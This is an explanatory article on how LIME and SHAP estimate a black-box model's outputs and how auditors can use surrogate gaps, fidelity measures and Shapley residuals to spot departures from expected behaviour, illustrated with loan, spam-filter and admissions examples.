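# Using LIME and SHAP to check whether a black-box model's outputs depart from what is expected

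## What does it mean to check a black box with LIME or SHAP?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Both use only the model's inputs and outputs. They run the model on altered copies of the input, record the outputs, and fit a much simpler model to them. The simple model serves as the explanation because it assigns each part of the input a share of the output. It also produces its own estimate of the output, which can be compared with the real one. A large difference is worth investigating, because either the simple model fits badly or the complex model behaves, near that input, in a way that no simple description captures.

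*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME to help people decide whether to trust a prediction before acting on it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum with one number per feature. It introduced SHAP, which chooses those numbers using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The LIME paper also noted that one can estimate how faithful an explanation is and show the user the result. Disagreement between the explanation's estimate and the model's output was therefore originally a warning about the explanation, and using it as a clue about the model itself requires separate evidence.

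### A loan model

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past records, that turns a description of a case into a guess about something not yet known. The items in the description are called features. *Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter by Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, uses a model of German loan applicants. The model has ten features, including the loan's amount and duration and the applicant's age, savings and checking account. It outputs the probability that the applicant is a good credit risk. For one applicant, called Charlie, this probability is 0.6014.

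The model adds up the results of many small decision trees. Anyone with the model's file could print every tree, but nobody could follow the whole sum in their head. The model is therefore a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but either cannot see or cannot follow its inner workings.

A linear model is the usual example of one that people can follow. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

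estimate = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here the x's are the features, the β's with matching numbers are their weights, and β₀ is a starting value. If the weight on loan duration were −0.01 per month, an extra year would lower the estimate by 0.12 for every applicant. Because each weight is the same for everyone, the model is easy to read, but it cannot represent a rule such as "duration matters only for people without savings" unless someone adds a term for it.

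Such a sum can also go above 1 or below 0, which a probability cannot. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* gives the standard remedy, which is to treat the sum as the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Charlie's odds are 0.6014 / 0.3986, or about 1.51, and the log-odds are about 0.41. Even chances give log-odds of zero, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

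The drawback of log-odds is that the same step can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.67 if the odds start even, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 if they start at 20 to 1. Anyone who reports a disagreement between two models therefore has to say which scale it is on.

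### Why work from the outside?

LIME and the general version of SHAP need only query access, which is the ability to send a model chosen inputs and read its outputs, and a way to generate plausible inputs. Lundberg and Lee also describe faster variants of SHAP for particular types of model, and some of these variants use the model's internals.

Auditors can often do no more than query a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators might handle AI, notes that vendors may be reluctant to explain how their models work or were trained. It cites a British survey in which half the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use, because it came from third parties. Regulators differ on what to do about this. American guidance lets such a bank rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity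 analysis, which means changing the inputs and watching the output. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. LIME and SHAP are organised forms of sensitivity analysis, so they fit the American approach.

### The check, step by step

1. Choose a target input, the single case whose output is in question. Here it is one loan application.
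2. Query the black box around it. The auditor usually sends perturbations, which are altered copies of the target input, and records the output for each.
3. Fit a surrogate, a simple model meant to imitate the outputs of the complex one, to those inputs and outputs. LIME and SHAP weight the perturbations differently at this point.
4. Subtract the black box's output from the surrogate's estimate on the same input. The difference is the gap.
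5. Collect the cases where the gap is wide and study them by other means.

Dandl and colleagues also tried fitting one surrogate for all applicants, which is less work than fitting one for each. They used a small decision tree and compared it with the black box on 330 applicants. The two agreed on 82% of them. The chapter treats this as good enough, which seems generous, because the black box rated 284 of the 330 as good risks, so a surrogate that called everyone good would have agreed 86% of the time. Of the 46 applicants the black box rated bad, the tree also rated 26 bad. Small models struggle to match large ones on all inputs at once, which is the argument for a local surrogate that only has to match the black box near the target input.

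For Charlie, the chapter fits a linear surrogate with two features, using a procedure closely related to LIME. The procedure weights existing applicants by their resemblance to Charlie, without needing to invent new ones. Having no checking account lowers the surrogate's estimate by about 0.10, and the twelve-month duration lowers it by about 0.03. The surrogate's estimated probability is 0.6449 and the black box's is 0.6014, a gap of 0.0435, or about 0.19 in log-odds.

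Agreement at one point could be luck, so Dandl and colleagues also compared the two models on the ten applicants nearest to Charlie, Charlie included. The average size of the gap was 0.112, so the other nine applicants averaged about 0.12, nearly three times Charlie's figure. The chapter calls this good agreement, but whether a gap of that size is acceptable depends on the use. A shift of 0.112 would take an applicant with Charlie's score from 0.60 to below 0.50, and many lenders would care about that. A large gap between estimate and output is a reason to suspect the surrogate before the black box. In that case, the chapter advises changing the number of features or the size of the neighbourhood (the set of inputs around the target, with their weights) and fitting the surrogate again.

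With many inputs to compare, people often boil the agreement down to one number, R-squared. In a regression, by the definition in StatLect's *R squared of a linear regression*, it is the fraction of the total variance that the regression explains. For a surrogate, the variance in question is that of the black box's outputs:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps) / (sum of squared distances of the outputs from their average)

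Suppose a black box returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on four inputs, and the surrogate estimates 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The squared differences between the two sets add up to 0.02. The squared differences between the black box's outputs and their average, 0.5, add up to 0.20, so R-squared is 1 − 0.02/0.20, or 0.9. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate no better than repeating the average output scores 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate agrees with the black box over a stated set of inputs, by computing R-squared over the neighbourhood.

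An auditor who uses SHAP for this check has to look for gaps at inputs other than the target, such as the perturbations. Lundberg and Lee require local accuracy, which means that at the target input, the attributions (the shares of the output assigned to each feature) and a base value must add up to the black box's output exactly. Done properly, SHAP would therefore give Charlie a gap of zero, however strange the model.

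### Three meanings of "expected"

An auditor might report that Charlie's score departed from what was expected. That could mean any of three comparisons, each with its own evidence.

| The black box's output against… | In Charlie's case | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| the surrogate's estimate (the gap) | 0.6014 against 0.6449 | query access |
| what actually happened (model error) | whether Charlie repaid | repayment records |
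| what experts expect | whether a loan officer would give a similar score, for similar reasons | knowledge of lending |

LIME and SHAP directly provide only the gap between a surrogate's predictions and the black box's. As Dandl and colleagues point out, a surrogate learns from the black box's predictions, not from real outcomes. Burger (2026) concludes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the black box's mistakes, so fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate tests. If a lender's model wrongly marked down everyone from one town, a good surrogate would too, and the gap would be close to zero.

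Measuring a model's error requires outcomes, usually many of them. Charlie will either repay or default, and a predicted probability of 0.60 is compatible with both. The auditor has to gather many applicants with scores near 0.60 and see whether about 60% of them repaid. Statisticians call this property calibration, which Molnar's chapter describes as whether 60% really means 60%. The auditor can't test it by querying the model alone. The test requires the lender's repayment records, which may take years to become available and cover only the applicants who got a loan.

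"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, relies on expert expectations to judge a model. It argues that people usually know something about the field and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons behind it. It mentions a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with what the model was supposed to predict. A model that relied on the ID could look accurate on the validation data, and a surrogate could copy it almost exactly. A doctor who saw "patient ID" among the reasons would reject the model at once. LIME or SHAP can list the ID number as a reason, but the doctor has to recognize that it shouldn't be one.

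Experts can also be wrong, so a model that departs from their expectations may be more accurate. Banking rules for certain credit models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report an observation from Dutch supervisors that AI models' unintuitive results sometimes turn out to estimate credit exposure better than traditional models do.

### How widely people use them

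Partial counts indicate that LIME and SHAP are both common, though no full count of their users exists. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025, but citations measure academic attention better than use. Interviews with 15 language-technology experts for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) measured use more directly. Eight of the experts had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME, more than had used any other method.

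In finance, the main evidence is the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which found that 75% of firms were already using AI. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81% of the respondents who used AI used some explainability method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing the same survey, say the most widely used methods were SHAP and feature importance (a general ranking of features).

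Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, most of them academics. Feature attribution, the class that includes LIME and SHAP, was the most popular choice, at 70.6%. To judge whether their explanations were correct, 44.1% of respondents had compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3% had used a quantitative metric, while 14.7% had done no evaluation but trusted the explanations because they matched their expectations. The share who said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality was also 44.1%.

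Agreement with expert knowledge is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For example, if a model relies on patient ID numbers, a faithful explanation will show this and look wrong to a doctor.

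## How does LIME estimate a model's output?

LIME estimates a black-box model's output for the target input using a small linear model. It fits the linear model by regression on perturbed versions of the target, giving more weight to those that most resemble it. Ribeiro and colleagues left several choices in this method open. The original Python package, lime, sets defaults for most of them, and some of these defaults have a large effect on the gap between LIME's estimate and the black-box model's output.

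### One comment, step by step

The *LIME* chapter of Molnar's textbook applies the method to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The black box is a decision tree too deep to read. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 0.99 probability of being spam.

LIME first needs an interpretable representation, which describes the input as a set of recognisable parts, each either present or absent. Here the parts are the comment's seven words, counting the smiley as one. The original comment becomes a list of seven 1s, and a 0 marks a word LIME has removed. The explanation can be a list of words even if the black box uses a different representation, as many text classifiers do when they work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words.

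LIME then removes words at random and queries the black box with whatever text remains. It also gives each perturbation a weight for its closeness to the original. The chapter uses the share of words left, and shows five perturbations:

| Remaining text | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
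| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Next, LIME selects K features, where K is the number that the user is willing to read, and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs using only those. If K is 1, the choice here is easy, because the probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is absent. This surrogate matches all five rows:

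estimate = 0.17 + 0.82 × (1 if "channel!" is present, 0 if not)

For the full comment it gives 0.99, so the gap is zero.

The chapter reports a weight of 6.18 for "channel!", not 0.82. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, but log-odds can, and the log-odds of the two probabilities differ by 6.68. The chapter's software therefore probably fits log-odds and shrinks the weight slightly. The Python package fits the probabilities directly, so two LIME implementations can report gaps on different scales.

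### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where "argmin" picks the g that makes the bracket smallest. For linear surrogates they use

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the black box. For a classifier, f(x) is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.
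- G is the set of models simple enough to consider, here the linear ones, and g is one of them.
- z is a perturbation in the form that the black box accepts, and z′ is the same perturbation as a list of 1s and 0s. The sum runs over all the perturbations.
- D is a distance, σ is the kernel width, and πₓ(z) is the resulting weight. It equals 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance. A larger σ makes it fall more slowly.
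- L is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K features and zero otherwise.

Apart from its sign, f(z) − g(z′) is the gap on one perturbation, so LIME fits the linear model with the smallest weighted sum of squared gaps. This objective doesn't require the gap at the target to be zero. The target is one point among thousands, and the regression will fit it less closely if that improves the fit elsewhere.

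Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate them using the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak features' weights to exactly zero. They start with a penalty strong enough to make every weight zero, then relax it until K features have non-zero weights. They then fit an ordinary weighted regression on those K features to get the final weights. Molnar notes that in practice LIME minimises only the loss, and the user sets the complexity by choosing K.

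The package offers the lasso as an option, but its default method depends on K. If K is six or less, it adds features one at a time, each time taking the one that most improves the fit. For a larger K, it fits all the features at once, multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the target, and keeps the K features with the largest results. The final fit is a ridge regression, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero.

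### Text, images and tables

LIME perturbs a text by removing some of its words. Knab and colleagues note that some versions instead replace those words with a placeholder such as "UNK", which keeps the sentence's structure.

For images, LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of connected pixels with similar colours, and greys some of them out. It uses patches because changing a few pixels rarely changes the output. By default, the Python package instead fills each removed patch with its own average colour. A patch of plain blue sky would hardly change, so LIME could estimate that it has little effect even if the black box relies on it.

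Tables are harder to perturb because a loan application can't lack a duration, so LIME has to replace the value with another. For a categorical feature, the package draws a category according to its frequency in the training data. If a third of past applicants had no checking account, about a third of the perturbed applications won't have one either. The surrogate receives a 1 if the drawn category matches the target's and a 0 otherwise.

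*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the LIME package handles numerical features. LIME splits each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds a quarter of the records. For every perturbation, it picks one of the four bins with equal probability and draws a number inside it from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The black box receives this number, while the surrogate receives only a 1 if the number is in the same bin as the target's value and a 0 if it isn't.

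If users turn the binning off, the package draws values from a Gaussian distribution with the feature's spread in the training data. By default, it centres these draws on the feature's training average, not on the target's value. Molnar calls this problematic but acknowledges that sampling widely makes some outputs more likely to differ from the target's, so LIME can learn something from them.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, LIME's explanation depends only on which bins the target falls into. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get practically the same estimate. If the black box scores them differently, at least one score must differ from its estimate, and that gap may reflect only the applicant's position within a bin.

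The table below lists the package's main defaults. The last two rows are calculated from its weight formula, which divides by 2σ² instead of the σ² used in the 2016 paper.

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Features kept (K) | 10 | 10 | 100,000, in effect all |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of features) | 25 | 0.25 |
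| Weight if half the parts change | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight if every part changes | 0.41 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Cosine distance depends on the share of parts that remain. The kernel widths for text and images differ greatly in value but have the same effect, because the LIME package multiplies the distance by 100 for text.

For tables, the default kernel does little to make the surrogate local. A perturbation that differs from the target in every feature still gets 41% of the target's weight. Close perturbations are also rare. With ten numerical features, each has a one-in-four chance of landing in the target's bin, so a typical perturbation changes seven or eight of them. Only about two in 5,000 perturbations keep eight or more features in their original bins, so the estimate for the target depends almost entirely on inputs quite unlike it.

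Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, also conclude that the default width is too large to be truly local. They measured LIME's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared gap) at several widths. On a diabetes dataset with nine features and a small neural network as the black box, the error was 0.018 at a width of 0.1 and 0.242 at the default of 2.25. They measured each error over a region that matched the kernel width, so some of the increase comes from fitting a linear model to a larger region. But an error of 0.242 in a probability is large enough to change many predictions from yes to no. In his chapter, Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and offers no better rule than trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense.

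LIME queries the model once for each perturbation, so using more perturbations also takes more time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbations to explain one output of a model with 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes. If a vendor charges for each query, an auditor would have to pay for thousands of queries to explain each output.

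### A worked example with one feature

A constructed example shows how the weights affect the gap. The black box is f(x) = x² and the target is x = 1, so the true output is 1. LIME samples the points 0, 1 and 2, and the black box returns 0, 1 and 4. The example leaves out binning and the ridge penalty to keep the arithmetic short.

With equal weights, the best line is 2x − 1/3. A fitted line always passes through the average point, which here has input 1 and output 5/3, so the estimate at the target is 1.67 and the gap is 0.67.

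Now suppose that the two outer points get a weight of only 0.1 each, while the target keeps a weight of 1. In the 2016 paper's formula, this corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.66. The average input is still 1, but the weighted average output is now

(0.1 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) / 1.2 = 1.17

The slope is still 2, so the line is 2x − 0.83, the estimate at the target is 1.17, and the gap shrinks to 0.17.

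| x | Output | Estimate, equal weights | Estimate, outer weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.83 |
| 1 (target) | 1 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.17 |
| R-squared | | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The gap at the target is now a quarter of what it was, but R-squared has got worse. R-squared compares the squared gaps with the spread of the outputs, and the new weights reduce the spread more than the squared gaps. The weighted sum of squared gaps falls from 0.67 to 0.17, a factor of four, while the weighted spread falls from 8.67 to 0.97, a factor of about nine. If both outer points have weight w, the gap at the target is 2w / (1 + 2w) and R-squared is (4 + 8w) / (5 + 8w). As w approaches zero, the gap approaches zero and R-squared falls towards 0.80.

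An auditor who chose between these two surrogates by R-squared would pick the one with the larger gap at the target. Both lines have a slope of 2, which is exactly the rate at which x² increases at x = 1, so both describe the feature's local effect perfectly. The equal-weights line does this even though its output is off by two-thirds, so a gap does not prove that the attributions are wrong.

### What the package reports

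According to the package's documentation, its fitting routine returns the intercept, the chosen features with their weights, the R-squared of the fit, and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. This prediction, named "local_pred" in the code, is the estimate the auditor needs to calculate the gap.

In verbose mode, the LIME package prints the surrogate's estimate and, under the label "Right", the black box's output. The label means only that the surrogate was supposed to match this output, which may itself be wrong.

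The package's standard chart shows the black box's probabilities and the feature weights, but not the surrogate's estimate or R-squared, which the user has to get from the explanation object. In the version of LIME for the programming language R, the chart prints an "Explanation Fit" between 0 and 1 for each case, as Gruber and Kopper show in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*.

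The pattern from the x² example also appears in real output. In one run of the R version of LIME, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) gave a probability of 1 that an iris flower belonged to the species *setosa*. The surrogate's estimate was close, at 0.991, but its R-squared was only 0.695, so it fit the forest's outputs less well around that flower.

The package calculates R-squared on the same weighted perturbations it used to fit the surrogate. With thousands of perturbations and ten features, the surrogate is unlikely to overfit them. The bigger concern is that R-squared measures the fit only on the kinds of inputs LIME generates, and for tabular data few of those are close to the target, as the bin arithmetic shows.

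### Limits that the inventors stated, and an early test

Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. First, the interpretable representation may be unable to express what the black box does. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can explain the label. Second, if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the target, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can use the perturbations to estimate how faithful an explanation is. They wanted users to see this estimate, which could also help in choosing a different family of surrogates when linear ones fit badly.

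*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies LIME to models of energy systems, using 5,000 perturbations per case and scoring the fidelity of each explanation with local R-squared. LIME did not work well on a neural network that predicts energy use, which the paper attributes to a very non-linear relationship between building type and energy use. But a yes-or-no feature such as "is an office" has only two values, and a straight line can always join two points, so the difficulty presumably lies in how building type combines with the other features.

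In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. Nobody knows the right answer for most black boxes, so they used two kinds of model that people can read, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees. They trained these models to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and made sure that none used more than ten words for any review. LIME used 15,000 perturbations of each review and could name ten words. On average, it recovered more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

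A simpler method removed one word at a time, always the one that contributed most to the prediction. It did much worse than LIME on the decision trees because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes several words at once, so it can detect effects that appear only when words are removed together.

The result is encouraging, but the models were easy to explain. Each used at most ten words, and LIME could list ten. Ribeiro and colleagues also tuned LIME's settings for the task and used three times the package's default number of perturbations. The test scored only the list of words, so a surrogate could include all the right words and still estimate the wrong output, much as the line through x² had the right slope but the wrong height.

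Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed LIME mathematically on tabular data. If the black box is linear, and LIME keeps all the features and draws enough perturbations, LIME's weights are proportional to the black box's true weights. Features that the black box ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME does less well on decision trees in their analysis than in the 2016 test, and it can produce misleading artefacts when it explains a tree using binned numerical features. The trees in the 2016 test used words, which LIME can remove cleanly, so those good results don't apply to a table of ages and loan amounts.

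## How does SHAP estimate a model's output?

Like LIME, SHAP estimates a black box's output by adding up one number per feature, but SHAP's sum always equals the output for the target input. The sum can differ from the output only for altered versions of the target, in which some feature values have been replaced.

### Coalitions and background data

A coalition is a subset of the features that keep the target's values while SHAP replaces the rest. The replacements come from the background data, a set of reference records that is often a sample of the training data. For the coalition {duration, savings} in the loan model, SHAP might take 100 past applications, overwrite the duration and savings in each with Charlie's, and average the black box's 100 scores. That average is the coalition's value:

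v(S) = average of f(target's values for the features in S, record's values for the rest), over the background records

The empty coalition keeps none of the target's features, so its value is the average output on the background data, which SHAP uses as the base value. The full coalition keeps all of them, so its value is the black box's output for the target, which is 0.6014 for Charlie.

Different definitions of a missing feature give different attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the choice of definition as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. The general version of SHAP ignores the values of the features it keeps when it draws replacements for the missing ones, so it can produce unlikely combinations if the features are correlated.

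The attributions also depend on the choice of background records. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with independent features, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the target's value and the average value in the background records. Suppose the weight on loan duration is −0.01 per month and the target loan lasts 12 months. The duration's attribution is +0.08 if the background loans average 20 months and −0.02 if they average 10. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the same applicant with different people.

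The documentation of the R package kernelshap gives 50 to 500 records as the typical size of the background data.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payout among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the black box's output and the base value.

To apply the rule, start with the empty coalition and add the features one at a time, recording how much v changes at each step. The change often depends on which features came before, so the rule averages it over every possible order. Grouping together the orders that give the same change leads to the usual formula for feature i:

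φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, list:

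- The shares add up to the whole payout.
- Two players who always contribute the same amount get the same share.
- A player who never changes the total gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares add up too.

These conditions specify how to divide a total fairly. They require the resulting sum to match the black box's output only on the empty coalition and the full one.

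### Eight coalitions

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The black box is f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, and its output at the target (1, 1, 1) is 3. The features are independent and each averages zero, so the product term averages zero unless the coalition keeps both x₂ and x₃.

The feature x₁ adds 1 whenever it joins, so its attribution is 1. The feature x₂ adds 2 if x₃ has already joined and 0 otherwise. Since x₃ joins before x₂ in half of the orders, the attribution of x₂ is also 1, and so is that of x₃ by the same reasoning. The base value is 0, so the additive estimate for a coalition is the number of features in it.

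| Features kept | Average output | Additive estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The estimate matches the output at the target, but it is off by 1 on four of the eight coalitions.

Kumar and colleagues compare this black box with a simpler one, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. It also returns 3 for this target, with attributions of 1, 1 and 1, but here the attributions give the right output for all eight coalitions. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 takes the simpler model's output from 3 to 4 and the other model's from 3 to 5. Nobody could predict this difference from the attributions, but the gaps on the coalitions would be a warning.

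### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, the general version of the method, gets the same attributions from a weighted linear regression. Its inputs are coalitions, written as lists of 1s and 0s as in LIME, and the outputs it tries to match are the values v(S). Lundberg and Lee show that the regression returns the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

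where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, trace the underlying theorem to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

For a model with ten features, such as the loan model, the formula gives these weights:

| Features kept | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
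| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1000 | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

LIME gives a perturbation less weight the further it is from the target. Kernel SHAP's weights fall and then rise again as more features are replaced, so with ten features, a coalition that keeps one gets the same weight as a coalition that keeps nine. Both are informative about a single feature, because keeping only one feature shows its effect alone, and replacing only one shows its effect when all the others are in place.

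For the empty and full coalitions, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. In practice, Kernel SHAP treats these two as constraints. The fitted sum must equal the base value when it keeps no features and the black box's output when it keeps all of them. Within these constraints, the regression minimizes the weighted sum of squared gaps. In the three-feature example, the six remaining coalitions all have the same weight, and their squared gaps add up to 4. No other three attributions that add up to 3 give a smaller total.

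### Why the gap at the target is always zero

As an equation, local accuracy is

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

where φ₀ is the base value. Exact Shapley values satisfy this equation because, in any order, the steps from the empty coalition to the full one add up to the whole difference between them. Kernel SHAP satisfies it because the constraint leaves no alternative.

The match holds even if the attributions are badly wrong. In Mayer and Wüthrich's version of the calculation, the regression estimates every attribution except one, and the last feature gets whatever remains of the total. If a poor fit in the three-feature example gave 2.5 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, then x₃ would get the remaining 1.5, and the sum would still be 3.

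Some of the software's settings also change the attributions while the total still matches the model's output. According to the SHAP package's documentation, Kernel SHAP has selected ten features by default since version 0.47. In a model with 50 features, at least 40 would get an attribution of zero, and the total would still equal the output. However, a chart that left out some of the non-zero attributions would no longer add up to the output.

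Removing the constraints from the three-feature example shows where the error goes. An ordinary regression on all eight coalitions, with equal weights, gives

estimate = −0.5 + z₁ + z₂ + z₃

where each z is 1 if the coalition keeps that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The attributions are the same as before, but the estimate at the target is now 2.5, so the gap there is −0.5. The gap is also half a unit, in one direction or the other, on each of the other seven coalitions. An auditor who looked only at the target would see that something was off. SHAP's constraints remove the gap at the target and double it on four other coalitions. Over all eight, R-squared falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

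So the auditor needs the coalitions where SHAP replaced some of the features. The package's Kernel SHAP object stores the coalitions it used for the latest case in "maskMatrix" and their average outputs in "ey". For each coalition, the auditor can add the base value to the attributions of the kept features to get the estimate, then subtract the average output to get the gap. Because the outputs are averaged over the background records, this comparison can miss errors on individual records that cancel out.

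### Zero attributions for a feature that matters

Kumar and colleagues also describe a made-up admissions rule that uses only gender and department:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2·g·d

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. The college admits an applicant if the result is above zero, which happens only if g and d have different signs.

If a woman applies to department 1, her result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the college rejects her. If a man applied to the same department, the change in gender alone would raise the result to −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, and the college would admit him.

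Now suppose that g and d are independent and both average zero. The base value is 0. If SHAP keeps only her gender or only her department, the average output is 1. If it keeps both, the output is 0. Adding gender first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Gender's attribution is the average of these two changes, which is 0, and the department's is also 0 by the same calculation.

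An auditor who read only the attributions would conclude that gender played no part in her rejection. The sum matches the output, since all three terms and the output are zero. But for each of the two coalitions with one feature, the additive estimate is zero and the average output is 1, so the gap is −1.

### The Shapley residual

Each gap applies to a coalition of features, but an auditor may want to know which single feature's attribution to distrust. Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual for this purpose.

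Picture every coalition as a corner of a cube (a square if there are only two features), with an edge wherever adding one feature turns one coalition into another. Write down how much v changes along each edge that adds feature i, and write 0 for all the other edges. If the feature always adds the same amount, it is possible to put a single number on each corner so that the differences between corners reproduce this list exactly. If the amount varies, no set of corner numbers can do so. The residual is what remains after the best attempt:

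rᵢ = ∇ᵢv − ∇vᵢ

Here ∇ᵢv is the list of changes for feature i, vᵢ is a set of numbers, one for each corner, and ∇vᵢ is the list of differences between those numbers. The numbers are chosen to make ∇vᵢ as close as possible to ∇ᵢv in total squared difference. The number at the empty coalition is 0, and the number at the full coalition is the feature's Shapley value.

In the admissions example, the best corner numbers for gender are 0 for the empty coalition, 0.5 for each single feature and 0 for both together:

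| Edge | Change due to gender | Difference between corners | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing → gender | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| department → both | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| nothing → department | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| gender → both | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The number at the last corner gives gender's attribution, zero, while the residual is clearly not zero.

When a feature's residual is large, its attribution averages over effects that depend on other features, so changing the feature may not have the effect one would expect from the attribution. The calculation also works for groups of features. In the three-feature example, x₁ has a residual of zero, while x₂ and x₃ do not. The pair {x₂, x₃} has a residual of zero, so these two features interact only with each other.

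Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on real data. They fitted a small decision tree that uses the time of day and the light level to predict whether an office is occupied. At hour 10, with a light reading of 320, the tree gave a probability of 0.01. The average output was 0.24 with neither feature known, 0.40 with only the light reading known and 0.25 with only the hour known. The light reading therefore raises the probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known.

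These figures give the light reading an attribution of −0.04, which looks negligible, and the hour an attribution of −0.19. When SHAP keeps only the light reading, the additive estimate is 0.20, but the average output is 0.40. When it keeps only the hour, the estimate is also too low by 0.20.

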